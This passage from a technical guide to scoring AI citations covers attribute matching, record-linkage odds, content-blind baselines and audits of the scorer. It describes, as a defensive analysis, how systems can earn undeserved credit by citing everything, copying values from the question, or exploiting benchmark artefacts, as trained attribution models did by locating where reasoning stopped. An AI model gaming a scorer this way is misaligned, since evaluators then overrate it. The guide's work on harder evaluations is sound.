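Mean attribute agreement gives partial credit:

$$s(c,e) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(c,e).$$

The program first computes the score for every possible pair. With payee, date and amount as the attributes and no tolerance, mean agreement is:

| Cited | P-317 (Northfield, 14 March, £480) | P-341 (Northfield, 28 March, £120) |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield, 14 March, £480 | 1 | 1/3 |
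| Northfield, 21 March, £120 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total, using each cited item and each reference item at most once:

$$M^* = \arg\max_{M} \sum_{(c,e) \in M} s(c,e).$$

This is called maximum-weight matching. Here the natural pairing has a total of 5/3 and the crossed one has 2/3, so the program chooses the first. Recall and precision are the total divided by the number of reference items and of cited items:

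$$R = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(c,e) \in M^*} s(c,e), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(c,e) \in M^*} s(c,e).$$

For all-or-nothing scoring, $m$ replaces $s$ throughout. There are two items on each side in this example, so precision and recall are equal:

| Rule | First citation | Second citation | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes must match exactly | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean attribute agreement | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
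| All attributes must match, with dates up to seven days apart | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same two citations can therefore score anything from 0.5 to 1. Which score is fair depends on why the date is off. A tolerance of a week is justified if the people who keep the ledger often enter payments a few days late, but otherwise it lets a mistake count as a match. Here it also means that only the amount tells the two payments apart, because 21 March is within seven days of both 14 March and 28 March. If the evaluator leaves out the payee because the question states it, mean agreement drops from 0.83 to 0.75.

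The one-to-one rule prevents double counting. Without it, a system could get credit for two correct citations by citing P-317 twice, or get partial credit against both reference items with one vague citation ("a Northfield payment in March").

Choosing the pairs by their total score also matters, because matching citations one at a time can lower the total. Suppose a system gets a date wrong and cites (Northfield, 28 March, £480), then cites (Northfield, 28 March, £120). The first citation matches each of the reference payments on two of the three attributes. If the program assigns it to P-341, the second citation, which matches P-341 exactly, is left with P-317 and scores 1/3. The total is then 1 instead of 5/3. Two items on each side allow only two pairings, but ten allow more than three million. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that Zhang and Liu use for their tables, finds the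 best pairing without trying them all.

### Partial credit

All-or-nothing scoring is simple to explain and hard to pass by luck, which is partly why Xu and colleagues chose it for OpenRCA. Each question asks for one, two or all three of the attributes, and a model gets one point if everything requested is right and zero otherwise. The scoring ignores attributes that the question didn't request. One question asked only for the component, and the model correctly named the server "tomcat01". It also gave packet loss as the reason, when the recorded reason was network latency, but the answer still got full marks.

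The best system in the original test, an agent built on the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.34% of the cases. It solved 16.78% of the questions that asked for one attribute, 9.09% of those that asked for two, and none that asked for three. Some of this drop comes from the scoring, which requires every attribute to be right. A system that gets each attribute right 80% of the time, independently, will pass 80% of the one-attribute questions but only 51% of the three-attribute ones. An all-or-nothing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attributes each question requires, and scores from two tests with different mixes aren't comparable.

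Later work on the same benchmark also reports partial credit, but uses similar terms for different measures. Xu and colleagues use "Partial" for the share of cases in which at least one requested attribute is right. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) uses "Partial Score" for the average credit per case. If a model gets one of three requested attributes right, the case counts as 1 under the first definition and as a third under the second.

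Gopal and Krishnan also explain how they score a half-hour window that contains two failures. The scorer uses the pairing of predicted and true causes that gives the best result, but the case scores zero if the model names the wrong number of causes. That rule is defensible when the system is given the number, as in their setup, but it would be too harsh for the ledger, where a system that found both payments and added a third would score zero. On one part of the market data, their pipeline with GPT-5.2 fully solved 14.10% of the cases, and 35.90% when it also had diagnostic rules derived from failures in another part. Current systems do much better than the 2024 results suggest, although these figures cover only one part of one dataset.

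All-or-nothing scoring can stop being informative when a task is very hard. *Take It from Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that take over a project halfway through. The agent has to work out the client's current list of requirements, each with several fields, from the earlier conversation and a new request. None of the six agents got the entire list right in any of the 312 cases where the right move was to go ahead, so counting only exact matches could not rank them. With partial credit, their average scores ranged from about 0.05 to 0.17, and the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly ahead.

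Averaging the attributes hides whether a value is missing or wrong, because both score zero. The Columbia Journalism Review study labels the two differently. An answer with the right article and publisher but no URL is "correct but incomplete", while the same answer with a wrong URL is "partially incorrect". A reader can work around a missing link, but a wrong one may lead to a different article. Counting and reporting the two separately takes no extra work.

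### Surplus citations and averages

An evaluator has to decide whether to penalize a system for citing far more items than the reference contains. Zhang and Liu don't penalize this, at least in their main score. They add up the agreement for each reference row, counting rows with no partner as zero, and divide by the number of reference rows. Leftover predicted rows don't affect the score. In the notation above, the score is $R$, with no accompanying $P$.

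In one of the paper's own cases, a stripped-down version of the system produced 72 rows for a trial with three reference rows and scored 0.46. Adding a row can never lower this score, so the 69 leftover rows carried no penalty. They may even have raised the score, because having more rows to choose from can produce a closer match for each reference row.

Wang and colleagues use a formula for their lists of requirements that penalises both kinds of error:

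$$F = \frac{2\sum_{(c,e) \in M^*} s(c,e)}{|C| + |E|}.$$

This is F1 with partial credit. Applied to the trial with 72 rows, it gives about 0.04 instead of 0.46. It is usually the better choice for citations, because someone has to read whatever the system cites. A current model can have high recall but low precision. In the same study, when agents had to pick out the earlier messages relevant to a request, GPT-6 Astra found 92% of the relevant ones, but only 23% of the messages it picked were relevant.

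In Zhang and Liu's main result, their system scored 81.0 out of 100 on 20 attributes from 23 papers, against 58.6 for the best existing agent. The gap is large, but it calls for caution, both because of the missing penalty and because they had tuned the system with this same score on 8 of the 23 papers. The task also produces records rather than citations, and although the system linked each value to its source, the evaluation did not score the links. The method of aligning rows is what carries over to evidence.

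An evaluator can calculate a score for each question and average the scores, or pool all the items and calculate one score. Zhang and Liu pool their reference rows, so a paper with 80 rows counts about as much as 27 papers with three rows each. Yang and colleagues pool their quotations, nearly half of which come from one of the eight collections of papers. Pooling makes little difference there, since the pooled rate is 92.7% and the average of the eight separate rates is 93.3%. The separate rates are still worth reporting because they range from 76.2% for papers on microalgae to 100% for two other collections. For citations, averaging by question is normally safer, because with pooling a few questions with long lists of evidence decide the result.

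### Why use attribute matching

The main advantage of matching by key attributes is its low cost. Once the evaluator has set the rules, a program can score thousands of citations in seconds, with no fees for a judge model. The same citations and rules also always give the same score, whereas a judge model's verdicts may vary. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) collect three verdicts from a judge on every answer, but use fixed matching rules to check whether the answer can be recovered from the saved evidence.

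People can also inspect the result. If a developer disputes the 0.83 in the ledger example, the evaluator can point to the one cell that caused it, the date of the second payment, and they can argue about whether 21 March should count. With a judge's verdict, they often have nothing so specific to argue about.

Finally, the method works on systems that describe their evidence in words. An evaluator can compare a system that returns record numbers with one that returns a paragraph by looking up the attributes of the numbered records and treating both as descriptions. But somebody has to turn the paragraph into fields, and that work can cancel out the effort the method saves. The Tow Center's staff read and graded the responses themselves. Wang and colleagues needed a language model to decide which descriptions referred to the same requirement before their program could pair them, so they still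 relied on a judge. Xu and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring answers in a fixed format with named fields. For the ledger, it would be enough to ask every system to end its answer with the payee, date, amount and purpose of each payment it relied on.

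## How attribute matching gives wrong scores

Suppose a system answers the ledger question with £600 and describes its evidence as two payments to Northfield, £480 on 14 March and £120 on 28 March. These descriptions fit P-317 and P-341, so comparing key attributes gives a recall and precision of 1. But instead of P-317, the system had read P-352, the deposit for gutter work, which has the same payee, date and amount. Comparing record numbers gives a recall and precision of 0.5.

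Attribute matching can also fail a correct citation, for example when a system cites the right payment but writes the date in an unexpected format. Undeserved passes are harder to notice, because developers investigate failures that seem unfair but rarely check passes.

### Agreement by chance

A wrong record can agree with the right one by coincidence. Suppose the ledger has 20 payees, 250 dates and 50 amounts, all equally common and unrelated. A record picked at random has 1 chance in 20 of sharing P-317's payee, 1 in 250 of sharing its date and 1 in 50 of sharing its amount. Multiplying these gives 1 chance in 250,000 of agreeing on all three. There are 999 other records, so the expected number that agree on all three is 999/250,000, or about 0.004.

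| Attributes compared | Chance that a random record agrees | Expected number among the other 999 |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | 1 in 20 | 50 |
| Amount | 1 in 50 | 20 |
| Date | 1 in 250 | 4 |
| Payee and amount | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Payee and date | 1 in 5,000 | 0.2 |
| Date and amount | 1 in 12,500 | 0.08 |
| All three | 1 in 250,000 | 0.004 |

If the evaluator leaves out the date, they should expect about one wrong record to fit as well as the right one. Such a match is rare with all three attributes, but an evaluator who writes 500 questions, each about a different payment, should still expect about two in which a wrong record could earn full marks.

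Real values are rarely equally common. *Linking banking transactions*, a worked example for the record-linking software Splink, uses artificial bank payments with only 151 distinct dates and about 1,400 payments close to 60.00. Some notes attached to the payments recur up to 48 times. A record with common values has more doubles. If a quarter of all payments went to Northfield instead of a twentieth, P-317's expected number of doubles would be five times as high.

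Multiplying the chances also assumes that the attributes are independent, but recurring payments break this assumption. Suppose Northfield receives £480 every week and the evaluator accepts dates up to seven days apart. Each payment then has two doubles, the payments before and after it. A calculation that assumes independence would predict about 0.04 doubles, since 11 of the 250 dates (taken as a year's working days) fall within the tolerance. P-352 could easily have a similar origin. A contractor with standard prices and a treasurer who pays all its invoices on the same day will regularly produce doubles.

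It's safer to count a reference item's doubles than to calculate how many it has. For each item, a program can count the other records that match it on the chosen attributes, within the scorer's own tolerances. Goga and colleagues did this for names by searching Facebook. For 60% of their Twitter profiles, they found a different person's Facebook profile with exactly the same name.

### The odds that a match is the right record

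Some attributes are much better evidence of a match than others, but counting agreements gives them all equal weight. The Statistical Society of Canada points out that such a count can't break a tie between two records that agree on the same number of fields.

Statisticians solved this problem for public records decades ago. According to the review *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), the first automatic system dates from 1959. It linked 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, using names, initials and birthplaces that were each unreliable. It found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were wrong. *A Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) turned the approach into a general model. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, the UK's prisons, courts and probation service now link people's records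 with software based on that model.

The model needs two probabilities for each attribute $k$. One is $m_k$, the probability that the attribute agrees when the two records are a true match. It is below 1 because people mistype and misreport values. The other is $u_k$, the probability that the attribute agrees when the records are not a match, which is the chance agreement calculated above. Let $\lambda$ be the probability of a match before any comparison. If the attributes are independent and all agree, then

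$$\text{odds of a match} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \prod_k \frac{m_k}{u_k}.$$

When an attribute disagrees, $m_k/u_k$ is replaced by $(1-m_k)/(1-u_k)$, and an attribute with no value is left out. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes $m$ as a measure of data quality and $u$ as a measure of coincidence.

Suppose that when a system describes a payment, it gets the payee right 98% of the time, the date 95% and the amount 97%. Before any comparison, the description could refer to any of the 1,000 records, so the odds for a particular record are 1 to 999. If all three attributes agree, the odds become

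$$\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{0.98}{1/20} \times \frac{0.95}{1/250} \times \frac{0.97}{1/50} \approx 226.$$

Odds of 226 to 1 correspond to a probability of 99.6%. Without the date, the same calculation gives odds of 0.95 to 1, which is about even. The table compares these odds with mean attribute agreement, the partial-credit score from the previous section, which counts a missing value as zero.

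| Comparison | Mean attribute agreement | Odds that it is the right record |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1 | 226 to 1 in favour |
| Payee and amount agree, no date given | 0.67 | about even |
| Date and amount agree, payee differs | 0.67 | 4 to 1 against |
| Payee and date agree, amount differs | 0.67 | 7 to 1 against |
| Payee and amount agree, date differs | 0.67 | 21 to 1 against |

Four quite different situations get the same partial credit. A citation with the wrong date is the least convincing of them, because correct citations get the date right 95% of the time and many other records share a payee and an amount. This depends heavily on $m$. If correct citations got the date right only 70% of the time, the odds in the last row would be about 3.5 to 1 against.

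Fellegi and Sunter allow three verdicts: match, no match, and undecided. The user sets the error rates they will tolerate, and the model calculates the cut-offs that leave the fewest pairs undecided. An evaluator could do the same with citations and have a person check the undecided ones.

Odds of 226 to 1 are too high when the ledger contains doubles. P-317 and P-352 both match the description on all three attributes, so the model gives each odds of 226 to 1. At most one can be the record the system meant, and the odds between the two are even. The model does not account for this because it compares one pair of records at a time and assumes that attributes are independent. Splink's *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage* advises against using attributes that largely determine each other, such as postcode and city. *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block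 sizes* (2020) describes a 1995 finding that the model's own estimates do not match the actual error rate, because attributes are usually not independent. An evaluator can therefore use the model to choose attributes, but has to measure the error rate by checking real matches.

### A high match rate with few correct matches

Konitzer and Rothschild (2026), in *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, measured how much the two can differ. They studied LiveRamp and Kochava, which link people's records to their phones for advertisers. Such companies promote their match rate, the share of submitted records they can link to anything. LiveRamp returned phones for 65.34% of the US voter records it received. Kochava did the reverse, returning voter records for 17.38% of the phones.

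A polling company associated with both authors had surveyed the users of some of these phones in 2019 and 2020, which made it possible to compare the age bracket and gender each user reported with those on the linked voter record. Age bracket and gender both agreed in 21.8% of LiveRamp's 119 testable links and in 23.6% of the pairs that Kochava had labelled as individual matches.

Even these figures are too generous, because with five age brackets and two genders, a wrong person will agree about 10% of the time. Let $q$ be the observed agreement, $b$ the agreement among wrong links and $t$ the share of links that are right. If right links always agree, then

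$$q = t + (1-t)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{q-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives estimates of about 13% for LiveRamp and 15% for Kochava. Allowing for mistakes in the surveys and voter records changes them little. If 10% of correct links disagreed because of such mistakes, the estimates would be 15% and 17%.

The LiveRamp sample is small and unrepresentative, and the products have surely changed since 2020. The 95% interval for its agreement is 15% to 30%, which means that between about 6% and 22% of the links were right. Even at the top of that range, most links led to the wrong person. Checking the user's state as well would have caught many of these errors. Age and gender agreed in 41% of the links where the state matched the voter record, but in only 7.4% of the others, which is no better than chance. By the same formula, about a third of the same-state links were right.

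An evaluator who reports only how many citations found a partner in the reference set is also reporting a match rate.

### Values the system could know without the evidence

Chance agreement treats a wrong citation's values as random, but a system can copy any value that the question states. For such an attribute, $u$ is close to 1, so agreement is almost no evidence that the citation is right.

The answer can reveal values too. Suppose the question is "How much did Northfield receive on 14 March for the roof?", which states the payee and the date and leaves the amount as the answer. A system that got £480 from a treasurer's memo can fill in all three fields correctly without seeing P-317, so its evidence score will just repeat its answer score. The original question is better because its answer is a total. But a system that knows the total and has found the £480 payment can still get the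 £120 by subtraction, and only the date of the second payment would show that it had found P-341.

An evaluator can test for this by giving a language model the question and the correct answer, but not the ledger, and asking it to fill in the key attributes of the evidence. Any attribute the model usually gets right should serve only as a filter.

### Guesses that ignore the content

A system can also score well by guessing where the evidence is. If the reference evidence is usually the first search result or the last entry in a log, a rule that always cites that position will often be right. Such a rule is a content-blind baseline, and a system deserves credit only for how far it scores above that baseline.

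Two audits from October 2026 checked for this problem in failure attribution, the task of naming the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. This task resembles citation because the system points to one item in a log and the evaluator compares it with a reference item.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies agents that handle customer service for an airline and a shop. In three sets of failed runs, a rule that always attributed the failure to the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. The paper's method, which used the agent's internal states, was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time.

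The rule did so well because of how the runs were labelled. In most of the failures, the agent stopped and handed the customer to a human. No single step had made the failure unavoidable, so the label was the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, only 66 had a step after which success was impossible. They tested the position rules on 38 failures with such a step, and the best was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

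Their correction is easy to copy. From a set of rules that always name the first, middle or last step, the evaluator picks the one that scores best on a random half of the runs, then scores it on the other half. The baseline is the average of this second score over many random splits. Each method's result is its accuracy minus the baseline.

They also applied a version of this to ten published results on Who&When, an older benchmark of failed runs of agent systems. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled the system, and a baseline that always names the first step is right 15.9% of the time. In the other 58, people designed the system by hand, and a baseline that always names the last step is right 12.1% of the time. Six of the ten results still beat the baseline by more than chance would explain. The strongest was 51.6%, from a method called RAFFLES on the algorithm-assembled systems.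 The benchmark's own best result on the hand-designed systems, 8.6%, was below the baseline.

A baseline is only as strong as the rules the evaluator includes. On the runs of algorithm-assembled systems, a rule that always names the second step is right 26.0% of the time, which also beats the benchmark's own best result on those runs (25.4%). The strongest systems scored well above this rule too.

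*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found less obvious clues in three newer benchmarks. Xu and Gao compared simple rules with models they ran themselves, mainly GPT-4.1 from 2025, so their results don't show how current models would do.

| Benchmark | Simple rule | Rule's score | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (one agent system) | Name the last step that contains any written reasoning | 99.7% | 58.8% |
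| AFTraj | Judge each turn by its own words, ignoring the others | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Aegis, F1 | Blame every agent | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Aegis, exact match | Blame every agent | 1.5% | 20.7% |

The Who&When Pro rule works because of how the benchmark's makers planted the errors. They added an instruction at one step and let the run resume, and in this agent system the resumed steps recorded no reasoning. Models trained on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% or more. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, these models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained models they tested the same way lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to find where the reasoning stopped, so their high scores were weak evidence that they could find an error.

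The tie on AFTraj is a coincidence, because the mix of questions happened to cancel out two opposite differences. The one-turn rule did better on planted errors (65.7% against 48.1%) and much worse on natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). It also isn't completely clear that judging a single step by its words is cheating, since Xu and Gao note that some steps may state the mistake plainly enough for a careful reader to spot it.

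The Aegis result applies to citations because blaming every agent is like citing every record. Blaming every agent scored almost the same F1 as a model that had read the conversation, because there were few agents to choose from and precision stayed high enough. F1 would heavily penalise citing every record in a ledger of 1,000, but it might not penalise citing every document in a shortlist of five.

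### Correct citations that fail

With the agreement rates used above, 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.90, so about 10% of correct citations would fail an all-or-nothing match. Each attribute the evaluator adds to exclude doubles raises this figure. A fourth that agrees 90% of the time would raise it to 19%.

Many of these failures come from formatting. In Aegis, Xu and Gao found 417 names in the reference labels that matched no agent in the conversation, and 275 of them differed only in capital letters or surrounding spaces. Ignoring these differences raised GPT-4.1's F1 from 50.0% to 67.3% and its lead over the blame-everyone rule from 0.8 points to 4.3. Numbering causes similar errors. AFTraj counts turns from 0, so a system that counts from 1 would be off by one every time.

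The program that reads the answers can also be too strict. Naagarajan and Streif ran the Who&When code with a small model and got 4.0% on a test where the published figure was 25.5%. The code accepted a step only if the reply began with a fixed phrase, which the model often left out.

Time zone mismatches are harder to fix afterwards. A payment made at 23:30 on 14 March in New York falls on 15 March in London. If the evaluator has the full timestamps, a program can convert them, but with only the dates, the evaluator can't tell whether they differ because of a time zone or a mistake.

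Amounts and dates may also differ for legitimate reasons. In the bank payments Splink uses, money arrives some days after it leaves, and fees and exchange rates change the amount. Splink therefore uses several levels of closeness instead of a single tolerance. Dates can be within 1, 4, 10 or 30 days of each other, and amounts can match exactly or be within 1%, 3%, 10% or 30%. Splink estimates from the data how much weight to give each level. It also counts dates as close only when the arrival date is later, because money can't arrive before it leaves.

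No general rule will turn "NF Roofing" into "Northfield", so the evaluator has to record in a list of aliases that they are the same firm. The evaluator should build this list from the data before scoring.

Attribute matching can give wrong scores when the system and the reference set divide the evidence differently. Suppose the bank combined the two roof payments, and a system that read the bank statement cites one payment of £600 to Northfield in March. Only the payee matches a reference item, so mean attribute agreement gives a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 0.17, although the citation covers all of the money. The evaluator can avoid this by storing the combined payment as another acceptable set.

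The reference answer can leave out valid alternatives in the same way. In TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs in which people marked the errors, 81.1% of the runs have more than one marked error, and the average run has about four. A system that names a real error still fails if the reference answer is a different one.

Sometimes a system scores badly because it was never told what counts as evidence. In the customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to name the decisive step, and it tended to pick an early mistake. When they explained that the label for an abandoned run is the point where the agent gave up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The runs were the same, so much of what had looked like poor reading came from misunderstanding the label.

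### Five checks on the scorer

An evaluator can find most of these faults before publishing any scores. No standard thresholds exist, but the criteria below are reasonable.

| Check | What the evaluator does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Planted decoys | Submits citations of decoys to the scorer, as if a system had made them | The scorer rejects all of them |
| Content-blind baseline | Scores rules that cite a fixed position, the most frequent item, everything, or whatever the question suggests | Each credited system beats the best rule, with a 95% interval for its lead that excludes zero |
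| Shuffled references | Scores each citation against the reference evidence for a different question | The score falls to the level that chance agreement predicts |
| Dropping one attribute at a time | Rescores every system without the payee, then without the date, and so on | The systems stay in the same order, and the evaluator can explain any large change |
| Hand audit | Has a person check about 100 passes and 100 failures for each system | The error that the audit finds is smaller than the gap between the systems |

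To make a decoy for the ledger, the evaluator could copy P-317, change the copy's purpose to another job and give it a new record number. The correct total must still be £600, because otherwise the decoy has changed the question. Decoys also mustn't be recognisable as additions. If they are all at the end of the ledger, a system can learn to avoid the end, much as the trained models in Xu and Gao's audit learned where the reasoning stopped.

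The best decoys are the ones that systems are likely to cite by mistake. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *They Are Not the Same*, tested models that pick out which lines in a conversation caused a speaker's emotion. The models scored nearby lines with similar wording higher than real causes further back, even though the nearby lines had caused nothing. So a good test puts the decoy close to other relevant records and the true record far from them. The evaluator should also run the systems with the decoys in place. A system that can't tell P-317 from its decoy will cite each about half the time.

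The shuffled score depends on the matching rule. For two unrelated payments in the ledger, the average attribute agreement is (1/20 + 1/250 + 1/50)/3, or about 0.025. If every question is about Northfield, the payee always agrees and the average rises to 0.34. A score of 0.40 on such a test is only 0.06 higher, so it is weak evidence that the system cites the right payments. An all-or-nothing match on the same unrelated payments would give a score of almost zero.

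Dropping an attribute can raise an all-or-nothing score but never lower it, and the size of the rise shows how many failures that attribute causes by itself. In the earlier example with the payment misdated 21 March, dropping the date raises the score from 0.5 to 1, while dropping the payee or the amount changes nothing. If dropping the date raises every system's score by a lot, that suggests a format problem. If it raises only one system's score, that system probably makes mistakes with dates. An attribute that can be dropped without ever changing a score is either redundant or too easy to guess.

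For the hand audit, the reviewer should see the system's citation and the full records, but not the scorer's result. The sample should include citations the scorer marked correct as well as those it marked wrong, because checking only failures can't reveal wrong citations that received credit.

### Correcting the reported score

The audit also allows the evaluator to correct the score. Suppose 80% of a system's citations pass. The reviewer finds that 12 of the 100 sampled passes are wrong and 8 of the 100 sampled failures are right. The corrected share of right citations is

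$$0.80 \times 0.88 + 0.20 \times 0.08 = 0.72.$$

The evaluator may instead know the false-pass rate $b$, which is the share of wrong citations that pass, and the false-failure rate $f$, which is the share of right citations that fail. Konitzer and Rothschild extend their formula to this case:

$$t = \frac{q-b}{1-f-b}.$$

The 12% from the audit is easy to confuse with $b$, but it is the share of passes that are wrong, while $b$ is the share of wrong citations that pass. In this example, 28% of all citations are wrong and 9.6% are wrong but pass, so $b$ is 9.6/28, or 0.34. Similarly, $f$ is 1.6/72, or 0.02, and the formula gives 0.72 again. Using 0.12 for $b$ would give 0.79, which still includes most of the undeserved credit. The formula is also unstable when $b$ and $f$ are large, because the scorer then passes wrong citations almost as often as right ones, and its pass rate depends little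 on how many citations are right.

Each system needs its own correction because systems make different mistakes. A system that searches for similar records will find the doubles that the scorer wrongly accepts, which a system citing records at random will rarely do. Suppose a second system passes 78% of the time, with 3 wrong citations in a sample of 100 passes and, like the first system, 8 right citations in a sample of 100 failures. Its corrected score is 77%, which puts it ahead of the first system. However, these samples are too small to establish which system is better. With 12 errors in 100, the true error rate among the first system's passes could be between 7% and 20%, which puts its corrected score between about 66% and 76%.

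### What better attributes can fix

Better attributes help when the wrong record differs from the right one in a field the system can report. Adding the purpose distinguishes P-317 from P-352, and an invoice number would distinguish them more reliably. Choosing attributes that the question doesn't state removes most of the credit for copying from the question.

If two records have the same value in every field, only the record number can tell them apart. Attributes also can't help when the question gives every value except the answer, as with the single payment of £480. In that case, the evaluator should change the question or require a record number. If the reference leaves out an acceptable set of records, a system that cites that set will fail whichever attributes are used.

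Matching attributes also do not show that the record supports the claim or that the system used the record, because a system can guess £600 and then copy every field from P-317 and P-341.

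## Checking that the cited material supports the claim

Attribute matching marks a citation of M-03, the monthly statement that lists both roof payments, as wrong if the reference set contains only P-317 and P-341. Often there is no reference set, because nobody knows in advance which web pages a research report should cite. In both cases, the evaluator can open the cited material and check whether it establishes the claim.

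Listing every valid alternative beforehand is difficult. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), a study of facts that recur in long documents, looked for repeats by searching for a fact's key words. Of the 202 blocks of text the search found, only 78 contained the fact. A verification step cut the list to 67 blocks, 51 of them correct. This raised precision from 39% to 76% but also removed 27 true repeats.

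A support check does not use the list. The evaluator splits the answer into claims, opens each cited item, judges whether it establishes the claim, and counts the results.

### Splitting the answer into claims

Suppose the system gives this answer:

| Sentence | Cited items |
|---|---|
| Northfield received £600 in total for the March roof repair. | P-317, P-341, M-03 |
| Of this, it received £480 on 14 March. | P-352 |
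| The other £120 followed on 28 March. | P-341 |

A judge who sees only the second sentence can't tell what "of this" means, so each claim has to be rewritten to make sense by itself. The second sentence becomes "Northfield received £480 for the roof repair on 14 March". P-352 doesn't support that claim, because it records a deposit for gutter work. If the rewrite leaves out the roof repair, the claim becomes "Northfield received £480 on 14 March", which P-352 fully supports.

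Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, measured how often splitting goes wrong. They used a language model to split the summaries that Google shows above its search results into claims, and two annotators checked the claims from 100 summaries. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, half of them because they made no sense alone, but the model had left out 273 facts, about one in six. The judge doesn't check omitted facts, so if they are worse supported than the rest, the final score is too high.

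The score also depends on how much text is checked as one claim. The sentence "Northfield received £480 on 14 March and £120 on 28 March", citing only P-317, fails if it is checked as a whole. If it is split into two claims, it scores half because P-317 supports only one of them. Scores per sentence are therefore not comparable with scores per claim.

### Opening the cited items

The evaluator needs the version of the source that the system had. In the Google study, fewer than half of the claims in the climate category passed, mostly because of weather queries. The forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler fetched them, often hours or days later, so the judge was comparing the system's claims with a newer forecast. Saving each page when the system answers would prevent this.

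Some sources won't open. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, could not retrieve about 15% of the cited addresses and excluded them from the calculations that needed the text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores a dead or blocked link as a failure. That is reasonable from the point of view of a reader who can't open the link either, but a paywall or a block on automated visitors is little evidence of whether the source supports the claim, so it's best to report these cases separately.

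### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

Gao and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement. Let $C_i$ be the passages that sentence $s_i$ cites, and let $\phi(X, s)$ be 1 if ALCE's entailment model finds that the passages $X$ together imply $s$, and 0 otherwise. The citation recall of a sentence is

$$\text{recall}(s_i) = \phi(C_i, s_i),$$

or 0 if it cites nothing. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

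$$\phi(\{c\}, s_i) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C_i \setminus \{c\}, s_i) = 1.$$

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. The final scores average recall over sentences and precision over citations. For the answer above:

| Claim | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|
| £600 in total | 1 | P-317: 0, P-341: 0, M-03: 1 |
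| £480 for the roof on 14 March | 0 | P-352: 0 |
| £120 for the roof on 28 March | 1 | P-341: 1 |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/5, or 0.40.

P-317 and P-341 get zeros in the first row even though they are the reference evidence. Neither gives the total on its own, and M-03 gives it without them, so both count as irrelevant under the rule. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule wrongly penalises a citation that supports part of a sentence. When they had people mark citations, they also gave credit for partial support, which would raise precision here to 4/5. The system could also raise precision from 0.40 to 0.75 by removing M-03, since P-317 and P-341 would then both be necessary, but the answer would lose the only document that establishes the total on its own.

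Without M-03, a strict judge might even reject the total, because two records can't show there was no third payment. The evaluator has to tell the judge whether it may assume the cited records are complete.

Evidence recall, by contrast, would be 1 for this answer, because it cites both P-317 and P-341 somewhere. Only the sentence-by-sentence check shows that the claim about £480 cites the decoy.

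### A working link, a relevant page and an established claim

A citation can lead to a real page on the right topic and still not support the sentence. Onweller and colleagues tested these three things separately. They had 14 models search the web and write reports on research questions. For every pair of a sentence and a cited page, they checked whether the link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

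| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4 had the best links of these models, but about half of its citations did not support the claims they were attached to. An evaluator who checked only links and topics would have ranked it near the top.

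The gap is probably smaller than it looks, for two reasons. Onweller and colleagues judge each page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both. The £600 total fails against P-317 and against P-341, although the two pages together support it. The researchers' program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Many people cite this way, but the rule penalises a report in which only the last sentence came from the source.

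The second rule may also affect their most surprising result. As GPT-5.4's limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 80.0% to 57.9%, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% for both models. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models get overloaded with information and mix up facts from different pages. That's plausible, but a model that searches more may also write longer passages between citations, which would lower the score even if it mixed up nothing. Counting only the sentences that have their own citation would help separate the two explanations.

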